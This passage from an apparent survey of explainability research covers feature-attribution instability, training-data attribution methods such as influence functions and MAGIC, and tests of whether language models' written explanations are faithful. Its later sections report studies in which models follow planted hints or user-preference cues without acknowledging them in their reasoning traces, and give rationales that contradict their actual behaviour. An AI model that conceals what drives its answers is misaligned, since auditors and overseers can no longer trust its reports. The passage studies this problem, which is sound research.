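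Researchers already knew that a feature's importance can vary widely among models of nearly equal accuracy. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes a mechanism for boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data. Each new tree in such a model corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If two features are correlated, the one that the first tree happens to use supplies the information they share, so later trees gain less from using the other. Caraker and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised version of this process, the first feature ends up 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the second, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this is about 5.3, but their experiments gave ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. A random forest has much less of this imbalance because its trees train independently.

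The impossibility result of Caraker and colleagues holds even without this mechanism. They prove that if two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and free of ties. A ranking without ties must put one feature first, say income ahead of debt-to-income ratio, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But one of the two models relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it.

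The DASH method averages the absolute SHAP values from models trained with different random seeds, so two interchangeable features receive equal importance scores. On artificial data with correlated features, the importance ranking of a pair of features differed between repeated runs 16 to 19 per cent of the time with single models, and 3 to 4 per cent of the time with averages of 25 models.

Twenty-five models are not always enough. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, the order still flipped about 30 per cent of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50. Caraker and colleagues estimate that keeping flips to 5 per cent requires at least

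M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the true difference between the two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one training run to the next. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth of σ, the number rises to 271, and reporting a tie is more sensible.

The theorem still applies to conditional scores when the two features have equal effects on the target. Conditional scores may help when the effects differ, but it is unclear how large the difference must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.3, 40 per cent of rankings flipped in one experiment by Caraker and colleagues and none flipped in another.

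Caraker and colleagues describe a lender's reason for refusal as a coin flip if it depends on the random seed. They suggest that the notice should name income and debt ratio jointly, based on the averaged scores. But if the deployed model hardly uses the debt ratio, that notice would not be as accurate as Regulation B requires. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend showing the model's own scores with a warning that they are unstable.

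A lender could avoid the conflict by basing its decisions on the average output of the 25 models. Because Shapley values are linear, the average of the models' signed scores would then faithfully explain the combined model.

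## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Feature scores explain predictions with the trained model held fixed, but an explanation can also identify the training examples behind a prediction. The natural test is again removal, this time by removing an example from the training data and retraining the model.

### The effect of leaving out one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask what would happen to a prediction if the model had never seen a certain training example. Call the example z and the prediction to be explained the query, q. The leave-one-out effect of z is

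f(q) after training without z − f(q) after training on everything

Here f is usually the loss on the query, a measure of error that rises as the model gives the answer less probability. If leaving out z raises the loss, z helped the model give that answer.

Directly measuring how a training example affects a prediction requires training a new model without that example. One new model per example is not enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary randomly, so two runs on identical data produce different models. To get reliable effects for 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 short texts, *LoRIF* (2026) repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which meant training GPT-2 Small 2,550 times. In a small experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the predicted effects of single examples had almost no correlation with the effects in individual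 runs, but the method did predict how removing an example shifted the average over many runs.

One can therefore ask what average model a training procedure would produce without z, or how this particular model would have turned out without z, given the same starting parameters and the same order of training examples. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, prefer the average because the effect on a single run can be noisy and idiosyncratic. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, argue that people often want to know about the individual model. They seem to be right when the goal is a faithful explanation, because the prediction came from a single run and reflects its idiosyncrasies.

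### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. At that point the examples' gradients, which pull the parameters in different directions, cancel out. Removing z takes away its pull, so the remaining gradients no longer cancel and the parameters move until they do. How far they move depends on the gradient of z's own loss, ∇L(z), and on how sharply the average loss curves around θ. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature. A single step towards the new minimum gives

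change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient of the query, ∇f(q), then converts the change in parameters into a change in output:

change in f(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the number it predicts for every input. Its training examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error, so the best parameter is the mean, 4. The example 10 has a gradient of 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change the parameter by −6/5 = −1.2. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four is 2.5. The estimate is rough because the removed example is a fifth of the data. With a thousand examples, the estimate would differ from the actual change by 0.1 per cent.

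Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples. If they all constrain a parameter tightly, removing z barely moves it. Leaving out the Hessian produces errors that similarity alone would also produce. In a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images of a 7 made the model worse at recognising a test image of a 7, because they looked so different that they made the test image seem less likely to be a 7. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help. With the Hessian included, the 500 largest scores for one image closely matched the results of actual retraining in a simple linear classifier of digits.

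The derivation assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for a large neural network. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters also has 10¹⁸ entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. The formula uses only the final parameters, so it cannot account for whether an example was used at the start or end of training.

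### Working backwards through training

Unrolling avoids these assumptions by following the training run. Each step moves the parameters a little way against the gradients of a few examples. If an example had been given slightly less weight, the steps that used it would have been slightly different, and so would every later step. The chain rule gives the combined effect on the final output.

In the one-parameter model, suppose each step uses one example and a learning rate of 0.5. If the parameter is 4 and the example is 10, the step raises the parameter by 3. Each later step halves what remains of this shift, leaving 0.375 after three more steps and about 0.003 after ten. The example therefore has much more influence on the final parameter if it came last than if it came early.

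Exact unrolling needs the model's state at every training step, and Bae and colleagues knew of no application to a network with more than 300,000 parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom made it practical for larger networks. Their method, MAGIC, trains the model on examples in a fixed order and saves some of the intermediate states. It then works backward through training from the query's output, step by step, recomputing the missing states and adding up each example's contribution. This gives the exact rate at which the output would change if an example were given slightly less weight. Using that rate to predict the effect of removing an example completely still assumes that the output changes linearly with the example's weight, so the predictions get worse as more data is removed.

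Other methods give up some accuracy to save computation:

- SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. It needed six saved states in their experiments.
- EK-FAC is a compact approximation of the Hessian, which makes the influence function affordable for language models. It uses only the final state.
- *TRAK* (2023) compresses each example's gradient by random projection, so that it has far fewer numbers to store and compare.
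- TrackStar, by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also compresses the gradients, corrects for parameters whose gradients are always large, and scales every gradient to the same length.

Each shortcut adds its own errors. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK's linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from the rest. It also finds that too much compression can destroy this separation. For methods that follow the training run, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces the largest error to a mismatch with the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

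### The linear datamodeling score

Because single leave-one-out effects are so noisy, researchers usually test these methods on groups of examples. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) for one query takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1 per cent of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
3. Predict each of these outputs by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
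4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, and the retrained models' outputs rank them 1, 3, 2, 4. The rank correlation is 0.8. A perfect method would score 1, and random rankings would average 0. The final score is the average correlation over many queries.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) compares four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The comparison used 50 queries and 400 retrained models.

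| Method | Part of the training run it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved states | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Final state | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Final state, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The gap between the methods is wider when measured by how much variation they explain. Ordinary correlations between predicted and actual outputs were similar to the LDS values, at 0.979 for MAGIC and 0.431 for SOURCE. Squaring the correlations suggests that MAGIC's predictions account for about 96 per cent of the variation between the retrained models, SOURCE's for 19 per cent and TrackStar's for 4 per cent. The LDS also ignores scale, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, MAGIC predicted the size of the loss as well, while the values from EK-FAC and TRAK were of the wrong order of magnitude.

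MAGIC's lead may come partly from predicting what would have happened to one specific run, while SOURCE estimates an average over runs and so cannot capture the random variation in any one of them. Even so, the methods that use less compute would still fall short as explanations of an individual model.

To achieve its accuracy, MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute per query as training the model, so 50 queries take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. EK-FAC and TrackStar can do most of their computation once and reuse it for later queries, although MAGIC was the fastest for a single query on a small image model. MAGIC also needs the saved states of the training run, which developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen do not release, so outsiders can apply it only to their own fine-tuning. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight never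 causes an abrupt change in how the output responds. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first usually fixes this, but MAGIC then cannot trace predictions back to the data used in those steps.

Within these limits, MAGIC works on fairly large models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to biological hazards, and used MAGIC to score each training token by its contribution to the model's answers on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent.

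### Influential examples and supporting examples

A reader who asks where a model got a fact probably expects a document that states it. Chang and colleagues tested whether influential examples state the fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and wrote prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". For each of about 5,400 facts, they ranked all the passages with TrackStar and with BM25, a standard search formula. BM25 counts the words a passage shares with the query, gives rare words more weight, and doesn't use the language model.

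Each of the top passages counted as support if a second model classified it as entailing the fact. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first supporting passage, so it is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

Influence was harder to measure, because nobody can retrain a model of this size thousands of times. Chang and colleagues used what they call a tail-patch test. For each of the top ten retrieved passages, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. They then averaged the changes.

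| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank of supporting passages | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Supporting passage among the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average change in the answer's probability | +0.83% | +2.11% |

Word matching with BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages moved the prediction two and a half times as much. BM25's mistakes in finding supporting passages don't fully explain the difference. In a smaller experiment with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues found that training on the sentences that annotations linked to each fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for TrackStar's choices.

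Many of the influential passages seem to make an answer more likely in general. For the prompt about where the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, TrackStar's top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California with the first name Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name, which is common in Ethiopia. For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40 per cent of the top passages entailed the fact, and another 40 per cent matched at least part of one of the names in it.

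If the model guessed from the name, the page about the professor is a faithful explanation, and an obituary of Shumye would be only a plausible one. But some odd results are probably TrackStar's mistakes, such as its top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was an announcement of a comedy podcast. As with the film-review explanation that highlighted "the" and "a", we can't tell from the oddness of a passage whether the model or the method is responsible.

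Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers and found a supporting passage among the top ten for 28.5 per cent of them, often because the answer was correct in another sense. For example, the model's output for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "actor", where the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, which suggests guessing.

The tail-patch test has two weaknesses as a measure of influence. It favours methods like TrackStar, because the effect of one small training step is roughly the product of the two gradients that TrackStar compares. It also measures what a passage would add now, rather than what it contributed when the model first saw it. A passage that taught the model a fact early on may have little left to add, a problem called saturation. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes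 the same distinction between an example's past contribution and its future value, and argues that evidence for one does not establish the other.

The result may also not hold for every model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia text, then took one training step on each method's top ten passages together. BM25's passages changed the probability of a generated sentence by 57 per cent on average and TrackStar's by 8.9 per cent, hardly more than random passages did. They counted falls in probability as well as rises, used only 25 queries and left out one of TrackStar's corrections, so the two experiments do not directly contradict each other. Still, they show that the ranking of methods depends on the setting. The basic difference between support and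 influence is better established than the claim that TrackStar measures influence well.

Chang and colleagues found that in larger models and after more training, influential passages were more likely to be supporting ones. This suggests that better models rely more on documents that state the fact, though the gap between influential and supporting passages remained large at 8 billion parameters.

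### Invented facts with known sources

Nobody knows for certain which documents a model learned real facts from. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a model on facts it does not yet know, so that the new documents must be the source. BM25 again beat the gradient methods on real facts, but the gradient methods were much more competitive on invented facts with varied wording.

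*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026) uses this design in its CATT benchmark to find out why gradient methods fail. It fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B on made-up facts. In one task, each fact is a new function that always returns the same value, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "The output of f2(67) is". In the other, each fact is a rule that sends objects to one of several queues, for example depending on whether a vehicle has stalled. If N documents teach a fact, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top N.

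Changing one property of the data at a time exposed two problems. When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors (documents worded exactly like the query but about an irrelevant function) reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, because a function's unusual name appears in both the query and the right documents.

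The evidence in a document is usually in a few tokens, so averaging scores over the whole document dilutes it. Suppose 2 of a document's 100 tokens contain the fact and score 1 each, while the others score 0. The document averages 0.02 and ranks below a distractor whose tokens all score 0.03 because they vaguely resemble the query. If we average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the right document scores 0.2 and the distractor still scores 0.03.

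The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −log(p/(1 − p)). A token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence therefore keeps only a hundredth of its weight, while an uncertain one at 50 per cent keeps half. After training on many copies of a fact, the model is confident about exactly the tokens that state it, which probably explains part of the harm from repetition.

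The fix is to use the gradient of the negative log-odds and to average only the highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per function and distractors, a method that simply multiplies gradients scored 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised this to 0.30, using the negative log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Making both changes improved the average scores of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

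In a stricter test using real facts, the model was retrained without the documents that each method ranked highest. If those documents mattered, the model should lose the facts. With the new loss, the drop in accuracy from removing TRAK's choices grew from 8 to 40 per cent. With both the new loss and token selection, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30 to 46 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the loss, and selecting tokens made little difference here. The right number of tokens also varied between tasks, and outside a benchmark there are no known correct answers to use in choosing it.

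In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) concentrate on supporting documents. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist and trained nine language models on them. They asked some questions plainly and disguised others, for instance as role-play. For each article they also made an "anti-document", which keeps the topic, names and much of the wording but removes or changes the facts needed for the answer.

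Under these conditions, the best ordinary search method placed a correct source in its top ten 37.3 per cent of the time. Adding evidence from the model's internal activity raised this to 42.3 per cent, and a ranking model trained partly on anti-documents reached 52.2 per cent. Word matching's good results on plain questions therefore overstate how well it finds sources. But the test cannot identify which articles caused an answer, which Li and colleagues accept is a separate question. An anti-document might have influenced the model by repeating a name, for example, and would still count as wrong.

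### When many documents state the same fact

CATT's ground truth counts all 50 documents that teach a function as sources of that function. But if any one were missing, the model would almost certainly still learn the function from the other 49, so each document's leave-one-out effect is close to zero, the same as an irrelevant document's. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) proves this for a simple model in which one example is enough to cover a topic. With two or more examples per topic, every leave-one-out score is zero and any ranking based on the scores is arbitrary. Some of the decline with repetition may therefore come from the leave-one-out target itself, even though the new loss reversed much of that decline. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that removing an example removes only the information that no other example contains.

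Redundant passages within a single input cause the same problem that redundant features caused in removal tests. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents that repeat some facts. For 41 to 56 per cent of the items, a test that hid one passage marked it as unnecessary, even though hiding every copy changed the answer.

The LDS does little to detect this. If each subset leaves out a random 1 per cent of the data, both copies of a duplicated document are missing from about one in 10,000 subsets, and ten documents that state the same fact are almost never all missing. MAGIC's near-perfect score is therefore very little evidence of what would happen if somebody removed every document that states a fact. Adding up the individual scores would not answer that either, because if each score is zero, the total is also zero. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions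 for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) improved the estimates for groups in linear models by including how examples interact, but nobody has shown that such a correction works in a large language model for the full set of documents that state a fact.

Shapley values can also divide credit among documents, just as they do among features. Another measure is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes. A document's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing the document changes the output. Suppose 50 equally good documents state a fact, and the output is 1 if the model learns it and 0 if not.

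| Measure | If one document is enough | If the model needs ten |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one document | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each document | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Responsibility of each document | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Effect of removing all 50 | 1 | 1 |

Which row is relevant depends on the question. A newspaper that wants to know whether deleting its article would stop the model from repeating a claim needs the top row, which shows that it would not. A developer who wants to remove the claim from the model needs the bottom row. Shapley values are suited to dividing a payment, but they reward copying: if one site wrote the original article and another published 49 copies, the second would receive 98 per cent of the money. They also cannot be computed exactly for real training data, because that would require training a separate model on every possible set of documents.

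The most accurate explanation of a prediction is usually about a group of training examples, for instance that 50 documents together taught the model a fact and no single one was necessary. Retraining without the whole group can test this, but it is hard to decide which documents belong to the group. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions Honolulu but not Hawaii. Even with every such sentence removed, a model might still guess correctly from documents about other people, as it may have done with Alemayehu Shumye.

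## Explanations that a language model writes about its own answers

People can also ask a language model to explain its answer in words. A sentence is easier to read than a list of feature scores, and it can express things that scores cannot, such as a rule with an exception. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may be false even if it is fluent.

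An explanation can influence a model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer. A language model produces one token at a time, and everything it has already written becomes part of its input. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can help cause it. If a model writes "12 × 7 = 84" and then adds 16, it may well take the 84 from its own text. However, the answer may already be determined when the model starts the trace. An explanation written after the answer can still accurately describe how the model reached it.

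Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe two more kinds of written explanation. One lists the input words that mattered most, and the other describes how a change to the input would change the model's answer, for example that a review would count as positive if "great" replaced "boring". They argue that training favours plausible explanations because models learn from human writing and then from human ratings of their replies. A Claude model, for instance, described adding two numbers by carrying the one, although it had computed the sum in another way.

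*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026, first published in 2025) divides faithfulness into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Much of the dispute about reasoning traces concerns completeness, because a trace can contain only true statements and still omit the factor that decided the answer.

### Adding a cue to the question

Researchers usually don't know which factors produced an answer, but they can add one themselves and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. In a 2023 study by Turpin and others, models saw a series of worked examples in which the first option was always correct. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this steered the models towards wrong answers, and their explanations changed to support those answers. In another example, a model judged whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible",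 and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options swapped places, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options.

Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the study put six types of hint into multiple-choice exam questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model often followed a hint without mentioning it in its reasoning trace. Their successors work more as agents and read emails, search results and stored notes as well as the user's message.

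Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, tested whether the source of a cue matters. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue about the user's outlook. The cue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, with identical wording. It was either a plain summary ("explicit") or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the outlook ("implicit"). The researchers checked whether the answer followed the user's outlook and whether the model said in its reasoning trace that it would tailor the answer. This is stricter than checking whether the trace mentions the outlook, because a model can note the user's politics once and then argue for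 the same side without acknowledging any connection.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also stated it less often for implicit cues. The share of answers that follow a cue silently is

silent share = share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state it)

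If a model follows the cue in half of its answers and states this in 80 per cent of those cases, it follows the cue without stating so in 10 per cent of all its answers. If it states this in 20 per cent of those cases, the figure is 40 per cent. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two sources by at most 7 points. The absolute rates differed with a second judge model, but the main findings held.

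A cue test can show that a trace leaves out a known cause, but not that the reasons in the trace are false, and it covers only the cue that the experimenter chose. A trace that mentions a hint doesn't prove that the model used it, since the model may bring it up only to compare it with an answer it has already reached. The test also becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores hints produces no changed answers to examine. Gema and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using questions without an agreed answer, where the models followed the cue about half the time.

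### Whether leaving out a cue makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have concluded too much from chains of thought that don't mention a hint. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and any short account of it has to leave things out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false.

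Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the usual test on three small models, with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, the models left it out of the trace at least 80 per cent of the time. The language model that checked the traces for mentions of the hint found only 31 per cent of those that people found, so the exact rates are uncertain. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their later comparisons using only traces without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

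They then generated 128 traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With 16 traces, this chance was close to 90 per cent for a small Gemma model given the professor hint. They interpret this as a sign that the model could report the hint but usually left it out for brevity. For the other two small models, the chance stayed below 50 per cent. For subtler hints, such as black squares marking an option, it hardly rose with more traces.

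This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces whenever mentions are possible. If every trace independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include a mention about 90 per cent of the time, but a user who reads one trace would still miss the hint 87 per cent of the time. The difference between types of hint does suggest that some influences are easier for models to report than others, as Zaman and Srivastava point out.

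Their better argument separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question and a trace. Then

direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, trace written after the hint) − p(original question, original trace)

Suppose p starts at 10 per cent. If it rises to 35 per cent when the experimenter swaps in the trace written after the hint but leaves out the hint itself, then 25 percentage points of the hint's influence passed through the trace. In the three small models, the indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly above zero on every task, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The traces therefore affected the answers and didn't only justify decisions already made.

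A trace can pass on a hint's influence and still mislead its reader. A model might choose arguments for option A because the professor favoured A, and then answer A because of those arguments. The arguments helped cause the answer, but someone reading them wouldn't learn that the professor mattered. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that a trace can be informative even if it omits the hint. But an auditor who wants to know whether a user's politics or an applicant's race affected a decision needs the very information that such a trace leaves out, so calling the trace incomplete doesn't make it safer to rely on.

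### Cutting and editing the trace

If an answer depends on the reasoning trace, changing the trace should change the answer. Lanham and others tested this in two ways in 2023. In one, they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. In the other, they inserted a mistake into the trace. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had reached it without the missing or damaged text.

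Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) cut reasoning traces after every sentence to measure how confident the model was of its final answer at each point. They tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only traces that had made the model more confident of that answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. This often happened after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace for Gemma 4 26B, and after 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The text after the jump often included doubts and repeated checks, but it had almost no effect on the answer. A sentence such as "Wait, let me verify this" is therefore poor evidence that the model might still change its answer.

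They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer 61 per cent of the time when they altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and 95 per cent of the time when they altered a fifth of those after it. The two conditions also differ because the model had to answer immediately after the altered early text, but could still read the intact early text when the changes came later. Even so, the results agree with those from cutting.

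These tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is accurate. A model might work out 17 + 38 internally by the same steps that it writes down. Deleting the written steps would then change nothing, even though they describe the computation correctly. This is the same problem as with redundant features, because the internal work duplicates the written steps. An answer can also depend on a trace that doesn't reveal what influenced the answer, as the professor hint showed. A trace with wrong numbers is also an unusual input, which may itself cause some of the changes in the answer.

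### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next. If a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as a reason, a reader should expect that a much younger patient might get a different diagnosis. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models now have successors, but the study is still one of the broadest tests of written explanations.

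The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and each had two possible answers. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. For six of the datasets, the similar question was a real record that differed in at most two features, so the test avoided the unnatural inputs that spoil many removal tests. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

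score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, the score is 0.04/0.20, or 20 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. The results were similar when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

A plausible explanation might help with prediction even if it contained no special knowledge of the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The score fell in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply by guessing at sensible reasons.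 The headline scores are therefore much better evidence that the explanations are useful than that the models can observe their own reasoning.

Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that when the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations of moral choices were the least useful overall, with an average score of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diabetes.

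Random variation in the answers explains part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78 per cent, but the actual score was 36. The test also averages over many yes-or-no questions, so it can't show that any particular explanation is faithful. As with a surrogate's fidelity, good predictions don't prove that the explanation describes the computation the model performed.

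In a related test, researchers ask the model to edit the input so that its answer changes, then check whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. The edits were mostly small, which matters because rewriting the whole input could easily change the answer. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among commercial models, so size may matter only up to a point.

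### Judging a single trace

Averages are little help to a user who wants to know whether one particular trace is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 1,000 traces from four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two experts labelled each trace and judged about a third to be unfaithful. They looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps or an argument that considers only the evidence for one answer.

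Shen and colleagues then tested eleven methods of finding the unfaithful traces. A language model that read the whole trace did best in most cases, with F1 scores between 42 and 79 out of 100. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged traces that were unfaithful and the share of unfaithful traces that were flagged.) It did worst on traces by Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because problems are harder to spot in that model's writing. Inserting mistakes into a trace worked fairly well in mathematics, where each step depends on the one before, but poorly on questions about facts, where the mistake was often put in a step that didn't matter.

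The labels favour methods that read the text, because the experts also judged by reading it. The experts could label a fluent but invented explanation as faithful, or reject an accurate account of careless reasoning because it skips a step. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the internal reasoning directly, and plan to check whether the visible signs match it. Until then, their labels are closer to expert judgments of plausibility than to the ground truth that researchers have when they plant a watermark.

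Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, instead trained a simple classifier on how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer as it writes. On traces for Qwen3, the classifier averaged 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.58 for a language model that read only the text. However, four of the five datasets came from FaithCoT-Bench, so the classifier may have learned to recognise what the experts disliked, which may not be unfaithfulness.

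*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* takes a more direct approach by intervening on the models' internal activity. In it, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five small open models on each question twice, once with a trace and once without. They used a second network to split the activity just before the answer into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then removed the features active in both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

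Removing the shared features greatly lowered the probability, while removing the same number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. So the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the trace. But the amount of overlap predicted the size of the effect poorly. Among the cases with above-average overlap, 54 per cent also had an above-average effect, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Some concepts that mattered to the answer didn't appear in the written trace.

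This test can show that two runs of a model rely on the same internal features. It doesn't check whether each sentence of the trace is true, and it depends on how well the second network has separated the concepts. The comparison also covered only questions that the model answers the same way with or without a trace. This mostly excludes hard problems, where the model needs the trace to reach the answer.

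### Models with planted preferences

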